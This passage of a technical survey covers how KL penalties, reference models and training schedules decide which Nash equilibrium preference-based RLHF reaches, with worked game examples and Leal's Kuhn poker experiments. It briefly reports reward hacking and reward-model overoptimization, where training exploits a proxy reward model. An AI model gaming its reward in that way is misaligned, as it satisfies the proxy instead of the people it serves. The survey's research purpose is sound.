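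The penalties in the two settings are on different scales. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60 percent preference is a reward difference of ln 1.5, about 0.41, while in the game it is an edge of 0.1. For weak preferences the reward difference is about four times the edge, so τ in the game corresponds to a β of about 4τ. Munos and colleagues chose β = 0.05 for their reward-based baseline. With that β, a 60 percent preference multiplies the odds by about 3,300, compared with 268,000 in the game at τ = 0.008.

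Maximizing expected reward and finding the equilibrium of the preference game can also lead to different policies when a constraint keeps the model from always giving the best response. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and responses 1, 2 and 3 have rewards 0, ln 9 and ln 2. The policy must give response 1 twice the probability of response 2. Mixing responses 1 and 2 yields the highest expected reward, 0.73, while always giving response 3 yields 0.69. But response 3 wins 50.5 percent of comparisons against that mixture, and always giving it is the equilibrium of the constrained game. Munos and colleagues point out that a strong penalty for moving away from a reference with the same two-to-one odds would impose roughly this constraint.

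### The preference collapse critique

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) criticizes the reference model's influence on reward-based training. The paper argues that a model should reproduce the distribution of human preferences, so that if 60 percent of raters prefer one of two answers, the model gives that answer 60 percent of the time. Training with a KL penalty achieves this only if β is 1 and the reference is uniform. If β is 1 but the reference gives the preferred answer odds of 1:9, the 60:40 preference multiplies those odds by 1.5, to 1:6, and the trained model gives that answer 14 percent of the time, even with a perfect reward model.

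When the reference model assigns an answer almost no probability, the trained model almost never produces it. Xiao and colleagues called this preference collapse. They drew pairs of responses from two models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the probabilities within each pair. The reference model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while those implied by the reward model were more even. The cause was unclear, but they pointed to differences in length, since a text's probability generally falls exponentially with its length.

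To remedy this, they replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, so that the model maximizes the expected value of r(y) − ln π(y). The solution is proportional to exp(r(y)) and doesn't depend on the reference model. In practice, models trained this way had trouble producing natural sentences. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's tokens are, rose from about 7 under the ordinary penalty to 2,344 for OPT-1.3B, and from 5.5 to 7.2 for Llama-2-7B. They suggested this may be because almost all strings of tokens are meaningless and the reward model is unreliable on them. Without a reference model, a meaningless string is as probable as a real sentence with the same reward.

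Xiao and colleagues therefore brought the reference back as a filter. Responses with a reference probability above a threshold count as plausible and get the entropy bonus, and all others get the ordinary KL penalty. The divergence between the trained model's preferences and the reward model's then fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. In theory, the relative odds of plausible responses no longer depend on the reference, but the reference still determines which responses are plausible.

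Whether the reference's influence is a bias depends on the target. Matching the raters' proportions isn't the goal of a preference game. If 60 percent prefer a to b, the only equilibrium of the two-response game is to always choose a. A weak penalty also nearly eliminates minority answers, even with a uniform reference. At β = 0.05, a 60 percent preference becomes odds of about 3,300 to one. Xiao and colleagues' argument about the reference applies most directly when β is near 1, the value their theory requires.

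### Other penalties and several references

Xiao and colleagues also argued that replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence doesn't remove the reference's influence. But the choice of divergence can change which equilibrium the penalty selects. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) replaced the KL term in the preference game with a general convex penalty and proved that the penalized equilibrium is still unique. One option is the forward KL divergence, KL(μ‖π), which reverses the order of the two policies and becomes infinite if π gives zero probability to a response that μ can produce.

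In the game of A, B and D, every equilibrium leaves out D, so every equilibrium is infinitely far from the reference by this measure, and the proof above doesn't apply. The equilibrium condition with the forward penalty is

π(y) = μ(y) / (1 − (Pπ)(y)/τ).

Solving it for the reference (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) and letting τ go to zero gives about (0.70, 0.30, 0), not (1/2, 1/2, 0). Under the forward penalty, D's probability shrinks only in proportion to τ. A's extra edge from beating D shrinks at the same rate, so it doesn't vanish when divided by τ, and A keeps an advantage in the limit. The two cases use the same game, judge and reference, and differ only in the measure of distance.

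Tang and colleagues also found practical differences when they fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-8B. A stronger forward penalty shortened the responses, while the ordinary penalty significantly raised the raw win rate. For Mistral, combining the two gave the largest improvement. They measured performance and didn't identify which equilibrium each penalty favoured.

Developers can also use more than one reference. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that a single reference limits diversity and carries its quirks into training. It solves reward-based training with a weighted sum of KL penalties, one for each reference. This sum equals a constant plus a single KL penalty to the normalized weighted geometric mean of the references. Since the constant doesn't affect either player's choice, the projection theorem also holds for preference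 games with this combined reference.

A geometric mean averages log-odds. If one reference gives two tied responses odds of 9:1, another gives them 1:1, and the two references have equal weight, the final odds are 3:1. A response with zero probability under even one reference is excluded, and a response with a very small probability under one is nearly excluded. The forward penalty uses the arithmetic mean, which keeps every response that at least one reference can produce. If one reference gives a response a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it one in a trillion, the arithmetic mean is about 0.25, while the geometric mean before normalization is less than one in a million.

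With one reference or several, a fixed penalty leaves the trained policy some distance from any equilibrium of the original game, unless the reference is already an equilibrium. Leal's *Steering* study measured a substantial loss against the best opponent for references outside the equilibrium set. The developer can close the gap by reducing τ or by using each result as the next reference. The second method builds on *NashPG* (2025), which treats the penalized equilibrium as a function of the reference.

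## How annealing, moving references and training length change the choice

Lowering τ and resetting the reference both close the gap that a fixed penalty leaves. A developer can also drop the penalty and stop training after a chosen number of steps. With the constant penalty, that makes four schedules. If training starts from the reference model, each schedule adds a different quantity to the starting log-odds of response a over response b:

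| Schedule | What training adds to the log-odds of a over b |
|---|---|
| Constant τ | The difference between their edges against the final policy, divided by τ |
| τ lowered slowly toward zero | The same, with the last value of τ |
| Reference reset after every round | The difference against each round's final policy, divided by τ and summed over the rounds |
| No penalty, T steps of size η | The difference against each step's policy, multiplied by η and summed over the steps |

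The last row describes multiplicative weights, an algorithm that multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × its edge against the current policy) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. With a fixed reference, only each response's edge against the final opponent counts. With resets or no penalty, the sum also includes edges against earlier policies, whose responses the model may no longer give.

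### Stopping early as a form of penalty

Suppose each response has a fixed reward r(y) and there is no opponent. After T steps of multiplicative weights, the policy is

π_T(y) = π_0(y) exp(ηT r(y)) / Z.

Taking T unpenalized steps of size η from π_0 gives exactly the same policy as reward-based training with a KL penalty of strength β = 1/(ηT) and π_0 as the reference. With steps of size 0.1, a thousand steps correspond to β = 0.01 and a hundred to β = 0.1. *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) points out the equivalence for a single step.

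Experiments with real models support this. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on language and robotics models. Many policies can solve a new task. Reinforcement learning tended to reach those with the smallest KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning could end arbitrarily far from it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) tested the effect of the KL penalty. Training maximized the score from one reward model, while a separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgment. At a given KL distance from the initial policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made the score level off sooner. The paper compares this effect to early stopping and warns that the result could be sensitive to hyperparameters. Even in the runs without an explicit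 penalty, the training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), implicitly penalized moving away from a recent policy, which made the distance from the initial model grow much more slowly.

In a preference game, the edges change as the opponent changes. If π̄ is the average of the policies used as opponents over the T steps, multiplicative weights gives

π_T(y) = π_0(y) exp(ηT (Pπ̄)(y)) / Z.

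The equilibrium for a penalty of τ = 1/(ηT) has the same form but uses edges against the final policy instead of the average one. With only two responses, the difference between their edges is the same against every opponent, so both formulas give the same policy. Munos and colleagues' τ of 0.008 then corresponds to ηT = 125, or 1,250 steps of size 0.1. If the starting model favours b by 1000 to 1 and judges prefer a to b 60 percent of the time, a overtakes b only after about 690 such steps.

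### What multiplicative updates leave unchanged

Chen and colleagues studied a variant called optimistic multiplicative weights, which updates a base policy π_t in two stages. It first forms a trial policy q_t by updating π_t with the edges against the previous trial policy. It then starts again from π_t and updates it with the edges against q_t to get π_{t+1}. They proved that if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability, these updates never change the KL projection of the base policy onto the set of equilibria.

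The proof first shows that Pπ\* = 0 for an equilibrium π\*, meaning that every response has zero edge against it. Let ρ be an equilibrium that uses every response. Two equilibrium policies split their wins evenly, so the average of the edges (Pπ\*)(y), weighted by ρ(y), is zero. No edge is positive, because π\* is an equilibrium. Since every weight is positive, every edge must be zero.

The update itself, in logarithms, is

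ln π_{t+1}(y) = ln π_t(y) + η(Pq_t)(y) − ln Z_t.

Averaging both sides with weights π\*(y) gives

KL(π\*‖π_{t+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_t) − η π\*ᵀPq_t + ln Z_t.

Because P is skew-symmetric, π\*ᵀPq_t equals −(Pπ\*)ᵀq_t, which is zero. The update therefore changes the divergence from every equilibrium by the same amount, ln Z_t, so the nearest equilibrium does not change.

An equilibrium that starts farther from the policy than the nearest one stays farther by exactly the same amount, so its divergence can never fall to zero. If the algorithm converges to an equilibrium, it must therefore be the nearest one, which is the KL projection of the initial policy.

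In the game of E, F, G and H, mixing the two extreme equilibria gives one that uses all four responses, so the lemma applies. The updates conserve the same ratio of probabilities that determined which equilibrium was nearest to a fixed reference. Starting from a uniform policy therefore leads to the same mixture as keeping a uniform reference fixed and lowering τ to zero.

The lemma doesn't show that the policy converges. Ordinary multiplicative weights uses the current policy as the opponent, so q_t = π_t, and it conserves the same projection. But the policy's average edge against itself is zero, and because the exponential function is convex, ln Z_t is positive except at an equilibrium, so every step moves the policy away from all the equilibria. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues demonstrated this in a three-response cycle whose only equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (0.2, 0.5,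 0.3), ordinary multiplicative weights diverged from it. Repeated rounds of DPO cycled between policies, each of which almost always gave a single response. In such a run, the response the final model favours depends on when training stops, even though the game has only one equilibrium.

Chen and colleagues proved that, when some equilibrium uses every response, the optimistic version converges from any full-support starting point to the KL projection of that point. The policy may oscillate widely at first, but its divergence from the limit then shrinks exponentially. For a preference matrix, any step size below 1 is small enough, and the step size affects the speed of convergence but not the limit.

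The time guarantee is much weaker. An earlier analysis, which also required a unique equilibrium, bounded the length of the initial phase by an expression exponential in 1/ε, where ε is the smallest probability in the limiting equilibrium. With 100 responses and ε = 0.01, that bound contains a factor of about e^1842. Chen and colleagues' bound is polynomial but includes 1/ε⁶, which is 10¹² in this case. They believe their bound isn't tight. The algorithm converged in all their tests on ten-response matrices, but they lacked the resources to test it on a language model.

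### Resetting the reference

The same algebra applies when each round's penalized equilibrium becomes the next round's reference. The equilibrium condition for a round is

π_{k+1}(y) = π_k(y) exp((Pπ_{k+1})(y)/τ) / Z_k.

This has the form of a multiplicative update with step size 1/τ and π_{k+1} as the opponent. So if some equilibrium gives every response positive probability, a reset never changes the KL projection, even if τ differs from round to round.

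Here the normalizing term works in the algorithm's favour. Since π_{k+1} has an average edge of zero against itself, ln Z_k equals −KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k), and

KL(π\*‖π_{k+1}) = KL(π\*‖π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}‖π_k) − π\*ᵀPπ_{k+1}/τ.

An equilibrium policy never has a negative edge, so each round brings the current policy closer to every equilibrium until the policy stops changing. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues proved that the sequence converges to an equilibrium of the original game for any fixed τ above zero, provided some equilibrium uses every response that the fine-tuned model can produce. The conservation argument shows that this equilibrium is the KL projection of the fine-tuned model, which their theorem doesn't establish. Under the same assumption, resetting the reference, lowering τ with a fixed reference and optimistic multiplicative weights all select the same equilibrium.

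In reward-based training, the equivalence holds without this assumption. After k complete rounds with penalty β, the policy is the original reference reweighted by exp(k r(y)/β), which is exactly the policy the developer would get by keeping that reference and lowering the penalty to β/k. With Munos and colleagues' β of 0.05, two rounds of training on a 60 percent preference multiply the odds of the preferred response over the alternative by about 11 million.

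*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch et al., 2026) compared these two schedules. They have the same optimum if every round converges, but they gave different results in practice. According to the paper, resets help because they lead to flatter regions, where small changes in the model's parameters change the reward less and the reward model is more accurate. Two schedules with the same exact solution may therefore train a neural network to different policies.

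### When training eliminates some responses

The assumption that some equilibrium uses every response almost never holds for a realistic set of responses. In the game of A, B and D, for example, A and B tie and both beat D, so no equilibrium uses D.

The term π\*ᵀPq_t is then no longer zero. If the opponent submits D with probability d, the term is 0.4d for the policy that always submits A and 0.1d for the policy that always submits B. While the opponent still submits D, the trained policy approaches the always-A equilibrium faster than the always-B equilibrium, and its KL projection drifts toward A.

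With very small steps, it is possible to calculate the endpoint. Let x, y and d be the probabilities of A, B and D. The average edge of a policy against itself is zero, so rescaling has no effect to first order, and

d(ln x)/dt = 0.4d and d(ln y)/dt = 0.1d,

where t is the number of steps times their size. The logarithm of x always grows four times as fast as the logarithm of y. If x₀ and y₀ are the starting probabilities, then

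x/x₀ = (y/y₀)⁴.

Training ends when D's probability reaches zero and x + y = 1. If x₀ = y₀ = 1/4 and s = y/y₀, this condition becomes s⁴ + s = 4, which gives s ≈ 1.284. The final policy is about (0.68, 0.32, 0), while lowering τ with a fixed reference leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Numerical solutions for the other schedules, all starting from (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), show how far the choice depends on the procedure:

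| Schedule | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, τ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Fixed reference, τ lowered to zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Reference reset every round, τ = 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Reference reset every round, τ = 1 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0 |
| No penalty, small steps, stopped at ηT = 10 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| No penalty, small steps, run to the end | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0 |

A penalty of τ = 0.1 and stopping at ηT = 10 should be equally strong, and they remove about the same amount of D. But early stopping leaves A twice as likely as B, while the penalty leaves it 1.2 times as likely. With resets, τ affects the result even though every value of τ leads to an exact equilibrium. A small τ removes nearly all of D in the first round, before A's advantage over D can add up. A large τ removes it gradually, as small steps do.

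The schedule can therefore reward a response for beating the early model's poor responses, even after the model has stopped producing them. This is arguably an improvement in this game, because the (0.68, 0.32, 0) policy wins 65.2 percent of comparisons with the starting model, while the even split wins 62.5 percent.

It also makes the outcome depend on how often the starting model gives the bad answer, not just on its odds of A to B. Small unpenalized steps lead to 53 percent A from (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and 90 percent A from (0.05, 0.05, 0.90), although both starting models give A and B equal probability. For a reference of (0.05, 0.45, 0.50), the unpenalized endpoint is about (0.30, 0.70, 0), which gives A three times the probability that the KL projection does.

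Lowering τ during training avoids this effect only if the policy keeps up with the changing equilibrium. If an algorithm takes steps of size η on the penalized game, the penalty multiplies A's earlier advantage by 1 − ητ at each step. When τ falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is now the number of steps, its values add up to infinity and the advantage eventually disappears. When τ falls in proportion to 1/t², the sum is finite and part of the advantage remains permanently. Even with the slower schedule, the advantage can take very long to disappear. With η = 0.1 and τ = 1/t, halving what remains takes about a thousand times as many steps as training has already run.

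All these results assume multiplicative updates. An ordinary policy gradient on a table of logits multiplies each response's edge by its current probability, so common responses change faster than rare ones. In the same game, starting from (0.25, 0.25, 0.50), let u and v be the total increases in the logits of A and B. With small steps, they satisfy

1 − e^(−u) = 4(1 − e^(−v)).

As a result, v never exceeds ln(4/3), about 0.29, while u grows without limit. When D has fallen to 1 percent, A has about 89 percent of the probability, and in the limit A has all of it. Neither calculation describes a neural network exactly, because a network's parameters affect many responses at once. Chen and colleagues made their neural version follow the multiplicative rule by sampling pairs of responses uniformly. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues call such sampling impractical when the responses are sentences,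 in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

### What published algorithms are anchored to

Munos and colleagues' Nash-MD keeps a fixed reference. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (INPO; Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) and Tiapkin and colleagues' Nash Prox also keep a fixed reference, but add an anchor that moves. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues' COMAL and *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO; Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) have only a moving reference.

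| Algorithm | Anchor | When the anchor moves | Limit in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Reference model | Never | Penalized equilibrium for the chosen τ |
| INPO | Reference model and current policy | The reference never, the current policy at every step | Penalized equilibrium for the chosen τ |
| Nash Prox | Reference model and an average of recent models | The reference never, the average at every step | Penalized equilibrium for the chosen τ |
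| COMAL | Latest penalized equilibrium | After each round | KL projection of the starting model, if some equilibrium uses every response |
| MPO | A recent policy | After a set number of steps | Same as COMAL, if each round solves the penalized game |
| Optimistic multiplicative weights | None | – | KL projection of the starting model, if some equilibrium uses every response |

COMAL's guarantee assumes an infinite sequence of reference resets, each made after training has reached the exact penalized equilibrium. When Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model Qwen2-1.5B, they reset the reference once, at the start of the third of seven passes over the training prompts, because improvement had slowed. The best resulting model won 51.3 percent of comparisons against the best model from an otherwise similar run with a fixed reference.

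Wang and colleagues proved that each round of MPO brings the reference closer to the set of equilibria. They also state that a two-player constant-sum game has a unique equilibrium, which is false when responses tie, so their analysis doesn't address which equilibrium training selects. The conservation argument fills part of this gap, but the practical version of MPO departs from the theory by freezing the opponent as well as the reference until the next reset. If training then converges within a round, it takes one step of ordinary multiplicative weights, which moves away from any equilibrium that uses every response.

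This may matter little over the three or four rounds that Wang and colleagues ran. In their safety experiment with Gemma-2B, periodic resets clearly outperformed a fixed reference. But MPO failed to converge in Chen and colleagues' matrix games, possibly because ten optimization steps per round were too few.

An algorithm can also settle on one equilibrium without a reference model. In *Why Last-Iterate Scale-Invariant Regret Matching Converges Linearly?*, Li and Huang (2026) studied an algorithm that chooses each action in proportion to its accumulated regret, meaning how much better that action would have done than the player's actual choices. They proved that play converges to a single equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum matrix game, even if the game has many equilibria. But the updates aren't multiplicative, so the conservation lemma doesn't show that the limit is a KL projection.

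The algorithms that keep a fixed reference have a different limit. At each step, Nash-MD forms a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference, with weights 1 − ητ and ητ, and then updates the mixture using edges against that mixture. INPO starts from the same mixture but uses edges against the current policy. In both, the starting policy's weight shrinks by a factor of 1 − ητ at every step while the reference is mixed in again, so the limit depends only on the reference. Nash Prox adds a penalty for moving away from an average of recent models. Once the policy stops changing, it equals that average, so the penalty vanishes and leaves the equilibrium condition for the fixed reference.

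The projection theorem describes the limit of these equilibria as τ goes to zero, but all three algorithms hold τ constant. Convergence can also be slow. Munos and colleagues bounded Nash-MD's divergence from the policy it converges to by 8/(τ²(T + 1)) after T steps. With their τ of 0.008, the bound falls below 1 only after about 125,000 steps.

Actual runs can be so short that the starting model itself acts as a penalty. Zhang and colleagues ran INPO for three iterations, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues report that they set ητ to one third. Three such steps from the reference apply about 70 percent of the total weight that the equilibrium formula gives to the edges. Without the reference term, three steps of the same size imply a penalty of 1/(3η), which equals τ.

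Removing the term should therefore change little, as Zhang and colleagues found in a model based on Llama-3-8B. With a preference model as the judge, the win rate fell from 42.6 to 41.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of responses to instructions, and from 37.8 to 36.5 percent on the harder Arena-Hard benchmark. These scores measure overall quality and don't show which equilibrium either version was approaching.

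In these language-model runs, the starting policy and the initial reference were the same fine-tuned model, so the results can't separate their effects. In small games where the two differed, Leal found that the selected equilibrium followed the reference.

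## Experiments on small games whose equilibria are all known

The duality gap measures how far a policy is from equilibrium, but it does not identify which equilibrium the policy is near. To find that out, an experimenter needs a game whose equilibria are all known in advance. Leal, an independent researcher, compared algorithms on such games in three studies from June, July and September 2026.

### The games

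Five of the six games in the June study are small payoff matrices. In one of them, the row player has three options and the column player has two. The entries are what the column player pays the row player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Middle** | −1 | 1 |
| **Safe** | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The column player's only equilibrium strategy is to play Left with probability 1/3 and Right with probability 2/3, which gives every row an expected payoff of 1/3. The row player has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. For any c between 0 and 1/3, playing Top with probability c, Middle with probability 2c and Safe otherwise guarantees an expected payoff of 1/3. The equilibrium with the highest entropy has c ≈ 0.218. The two players have different options here, unlike in a preference game, but the projection rule for a fixed reference works the same way.

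The sixth game is Kuhn poker. Two players each put in one chip, draw a card from a deck of one jack, one queen and one king, and can bet one more chip. At equilibrium, the first player can bluff by betting with a jack with any probability α from 0 to 1/3. The first player must also bet with a king with probability 3α and, when holding a queen, call a bet with probability 1/3 + α. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy. The maximum-entropy equilibrium has α ≈ 0.201.

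### Which equilibrium each algorithm reaches

Leal compared two families of algorithms. One family, regret-averaging methods, outputs the average of all the policies used during training. The best known is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). At each decision, it adds up how much better each action would have done than the player's actual choices, then picks actions in proportion to the positive totals. CFR+ resets negative totals to zero and gives later policies more weight in the average. Fictitious play, an older method, has each player respond optimally to the opponent's average past play.

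Regularized self-play outputs the final policy instead. *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022) introduced magnetic mirror descent, which combines a multiplicative update with a pull towards a reference policy. Regularized Nash dynamics (R-NaD), which was used to train a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level, makes similar updates but periodically resets the reference to the current policy.

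All runs started from a uniform policy, which was also the first reference policy for R-NaD. The table gives the probability that identifies the equilibrium each method reached. In the game with a two-dimensional set of equilibria, it takes two probabilities to identify an equilibrium, and the table gives only the first.

| Game | Maximum entropy | R-NaD | CFR+ | CFR | Fictitious play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
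| Matching pennies, one safe row | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| Matching pennies, two safe rows | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| Matching pennies, one option duplicated | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.504 |
| The game shown above | 0.218 | 0.218 | 0.275 | 0.293 | 0.332 |
| Two-dimensional set | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.246 | 0.264 | 0.332 |
| Kuhn poker | 0.201 | 0.180 | 0.068 | 0.005 (not converged) | 0.203 |

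In the first two games, the uniform starting policy is already the maximum-entropy equilibrium, so agreement there shows little. The families give different results in the last three games. Magnetic mirror descent with a weak pull towards a fixed reference, and multiplicative weights with no penalty, failed to converge in four of the six games.

Leal then generated 180 random games, each combining a two-by-two game with one to three safe rows. Both R-NaD and CFR+ converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the maximum-entropy equilibrium in all 162, with a median error of 0.0002, while CFR+ ended at a lower entropy in 94 percent of them. R-NaD needed a step size scaled to each game's payoffs, and with a fixed step size it failed to converge in about half of the games.

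Each of these matrix games has an equilibrium that uses all the options, so R-NaD's result follows from the conservation argument for moving references, provided that R-NaD converges. The matrix-game experiments confirm this prediction but don't test it on games whose equilibria leave some options out. Kuhn poker is the only such game in the set, and R-NaD's result there was slightly off.

The cause of CFR+'s drift is unknown. More training made it worse. In the game shown above, CFR+ moved from 0.272 after 2,000 iterations to 0.283 after 200,000, while R-NaD stayed at 0.218. Replacing the rule that ignores negative regrets, which is commonly thought to cause the drift, did not help. When Leal used a softmax instead of that rule in CFR, the result moved even farther away, from 0.293 to 0.334.

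The evidence on regret averaging in Kuhn poker conflicts. In *Preference-CFR*, Ju, Tellier and colleagues (2024) ran CFR from 30 random starting strategies, and every run ended near α = 0.2, almost exactly the maximum-entropy equilibrium. In a simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, the average strategies of CFR and CFR+ moved back and forth along the set of equilibria during training. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from when each run stopped.

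Ju and colleagues conjecture that the starting policy never affects which equilibrium regret matching, the rule inside CFR, reaches. To reach other equilibria in Kuhn poker, they had to change the rule by multiplying the regrets of preferred actions by a constant. If the conjecture is right, the starting policy affects the outcome of self-play only under certain algorithms, including multiplicative ones.

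### The discrepancy in Kuhn poker

Leal (2026), in *The Curvature Shadow*, investigated why R-NaD reached α = 0.180 in Kuhn poker instead of 0.201. The policy it found was an exact equilibrium with 99.7 percent of the maximum entropy. Near a smooth peak, entropy falls with the square of the distance, so an equilibrium at distance g from the peak has an entropy shortfall of δ ≈ κg²/2, where κ is the curvature. Solving for the distance gives

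g ≈ √(2δ/κ).

With δ = 0.00083 and κ = 4.0, the formula gives a distance of 0.0204, and the measured distance was 0.0205. So a very small loss of entropy produces a visible difference in how often the player bluffs.

This match doesn't explain why R-NaD misses the peak, because the formula holds for any equilibrium near the peak. Varying the strength of the penalty gives better evidence. As Leal lowered τ from 0.80 to 0.18, the distance fell from 0.0222 to 0.0115. At τ = 0.10 the policy cycled instead of converging. Leal concludes that the distance would vanish with the penalty, but about half of it remained at the weakest penalties for which the policy still converged.

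Leal hypothesizes that the error arises because R-NaD's updates depend on how often play reaches each decision. Resetting the reference could also explain it. Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker leaves out some actions, such as calling a bet with a jack, and resets can cause an error in games like this. In the earlier game of A, B and D, whose equilibria leave out D, a policy that starts from a uniform reference, with τ = 0.5 and a reset after each exactly solved round, approaches about (0.59, 0.41, 0) rather than the maximum-entropy equilibrium (0.5, 0.5, 0). This error also shrinks as τ falls, as it did in Kuhn poker. Leal's experiments don't distinguish between the two explanations.

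### Choosing an equilibrium through the reference

In the September study, Leal tried to steer training to a chosen equilibrium by using that equilibrium as the reference. The main test covered Kuhn poker and the four matrix games other than the two-dimensional one, with nine targets per game and 20 runs per target. With a fixed reference, the policy ended an average of 0.002 from the target. When the reference started at the target and was periodically reset, the average error was 0.007 and the median duality gap was 0.00005.

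The theory predicts success when the reference is fixed and is itself an equilibrium. Resets are a harder test because the policy starts away from that equilibrium, so an early reset can replace the reference with a policy that hasn't reached it yet. In Kuhn poker, Leal used references at α = 0.03 and α = 0.30. Without resets, the final policies were 0.270 apart. With a reset every ten iterations, the most frequent schedule, they ended at 0.069 and 0.318, which is 0.249 apart.

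Another Kuhn poker test separated the effect of the reference from that of the starting policy. When the policy started at α = 0.05 and the reference was at 0.30, training ended at 0.300. When Leal swapped the two values, training ended at 0.050. Both results held across 20 runs. Random starting policies in the July study had led to equilibria with α from 0.057 to 0.258, but Leal treated the initialization and the reference as a single influence in that study.

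Leal also replaced the table of probabilities with small neural networks, again in Kuhn poker. Across 30 runs per target, a multilayer perceptron with 16 hidden units and 770 parameters stayed within 0.03 of the table's results at all nine targets. An attention network with 490 parameters differed by up to 0.043. When Leal gave the attention network the perceptron's learning rate and a similar number of parameters, the largest difference between the two fell to 0.018, which was not statistically significant. The attention network's results still varied 1.6 times as much from run to run.

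### Where steering fails

The average error was 0.007, but it varied widely between games. The game shown above averaged 0.029, while each of the other four averaged below 0.006. Its errors came mostly from targets near the upper end of the range. A target of 0.28 led to about 0.196, and a target of 0.32 led to about 0.186. Both results were almost exact equilibria, but not the requested ones. The two-dimensional game had the same problem. Fifteen targets had an average error of 0.0012, but six others, the nearest to one boundary, averaged 0.139.

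The original step size caused a less visible failure, which a developer who measured only the duality gap would have missed. Training on matching pennies with one safe row produced policies with a median duality gap of just 0.0007, but they were scattered along the set of equilibria, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 between runs. A single run in an earlier version of the study had landed near the maximum-entropy equilibrium by luck. With a step a quarter as large, every run reached that equilibrium.

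References that are not equilibria are the most relevant case for preference training, because a fine-tuned model is unlikely to be an equilibrium. Leal tested 75 such references, holding each fixed. The final policy was on average 0.012 from the predicted projection. Part of this error came from assigning the final policy a position on the set of equilibria when it wasn't in that set. The average error was 0.004 when measured from the equilibrium nearest the final policy.

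These policies were also easy to beat, with duality gaps of roughly 0.08 to 0.25. Weakening the penalty helped only up to a point. In one Kuhn poker series, lowering τ from 2.0 to 0.35 moved α from 0.311 to 0.162, close to the predicted 0.152, and cut the gap from 0.25 to 0.085. At τ = 0.25, training became unstable, α fell to 0.041 and the gap rose to 0.195. For comparison, the game's value to the first player is only −1/18, or about −0.056.

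Resetting the reference removes this gap but makes the outcome harder to predict. In the June study, Leal biased R-NaD's first reference towards betting in Kuhn poker. Every run reached an exact equilibrium, with α between 0.08 and 0.18. For moderate biases, α moved in the same direction as the projection. For extreme biases, α rose and then fell while the projection kept rising. In the September study, a reference tilted towards the safer action led to α = 0.115, but the projection was 0.029.

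### What remains a conjecture

Leal conjectures that in every two-player zero-sum game, R-NaD converges to the KL projection of its first reference. The conservation argument supports this for matrix games with an equilibrium that uses every option. But resets with a constant τ in the game of A, B and D are a counterexample to the conjecture as stated. A narrower version, in which τ also goes to zero, could still be true.

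In a sequential game such as Kuhn poker, a policy has a separate distribution for each decision, and there is more than one way to combine their distances from the reference. If every decision counts equally, the equilibrium nearest to the uniform reference has α = 0.201. In the September study, Leal weighted each decision by how often play reaches it, which gives 0.216. R-NaD's result of about 0.18 is closer to 0.201, but matches neither value exactly.

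Convergence is also uncertain for some methods. *NashDreamer* (2026), a study of learning in games with hidden information, reports that no convergence results are known for magnetic mirror descent when the reference moves or the penalty shrinks during training.

A preference game over single responses avoids the sequential problem. Although a language model writes one token at a time, the opponent doesn't act between tokens, so each complete response can count as one option in a matrix game. A conversation with several turns, however, can be a sequential game.

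### Effects on play

All equilibria do equally well against an opponent who always responds optimally. Leal confirmed this for nine steered Kuhn poker policies, whose worst-case payoffs differed by only 0.00014.

The equilibria did perform differently against opponents who folded or called too often. In Kuhn poker, the equilibrium from R-NaD did at least as well as the one from CFR+ in all 25 comparisons, and better by up to 0.018 chips per hand, about a third of the size of the game's value. In the matrix games, the largest difference in each game was between 0.003 and 0.008, and neither equilibrium was always better. In both asymmetric games, CFR+'s equilibrium did better against 17 of the 25 opponents.

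These figures compare only the equilibria that two algorithms reached, so they don't show how much the choice could matter. Čermák, Bošanský and Lisý (2014), in *Practical Performance of Refinements of Nash Equilibria in Extensive-Form Zero-Sum Games*, compared how well the best and worst equilibrium strategies perform against imperfect opponents and found a significant difference. Refinements of equilibrium, such as ruling out weakly dominated strategies, usually performed close to the best. Maximum-entropy selection doesn't rule out weakly dominated strategies. In the game of A, B and D, it gives half the probability to B, which A weakly dominates.

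### Preference matrices and larger policies

Leal's games have between 2 and 12 decision points, and the algorithms received exact payoffs instead of sampled estimates. The September results use the best of about 60 policy snapshots from each run. Leal is the sole author of all three studies, and Kuhn poker is their only sequential game.

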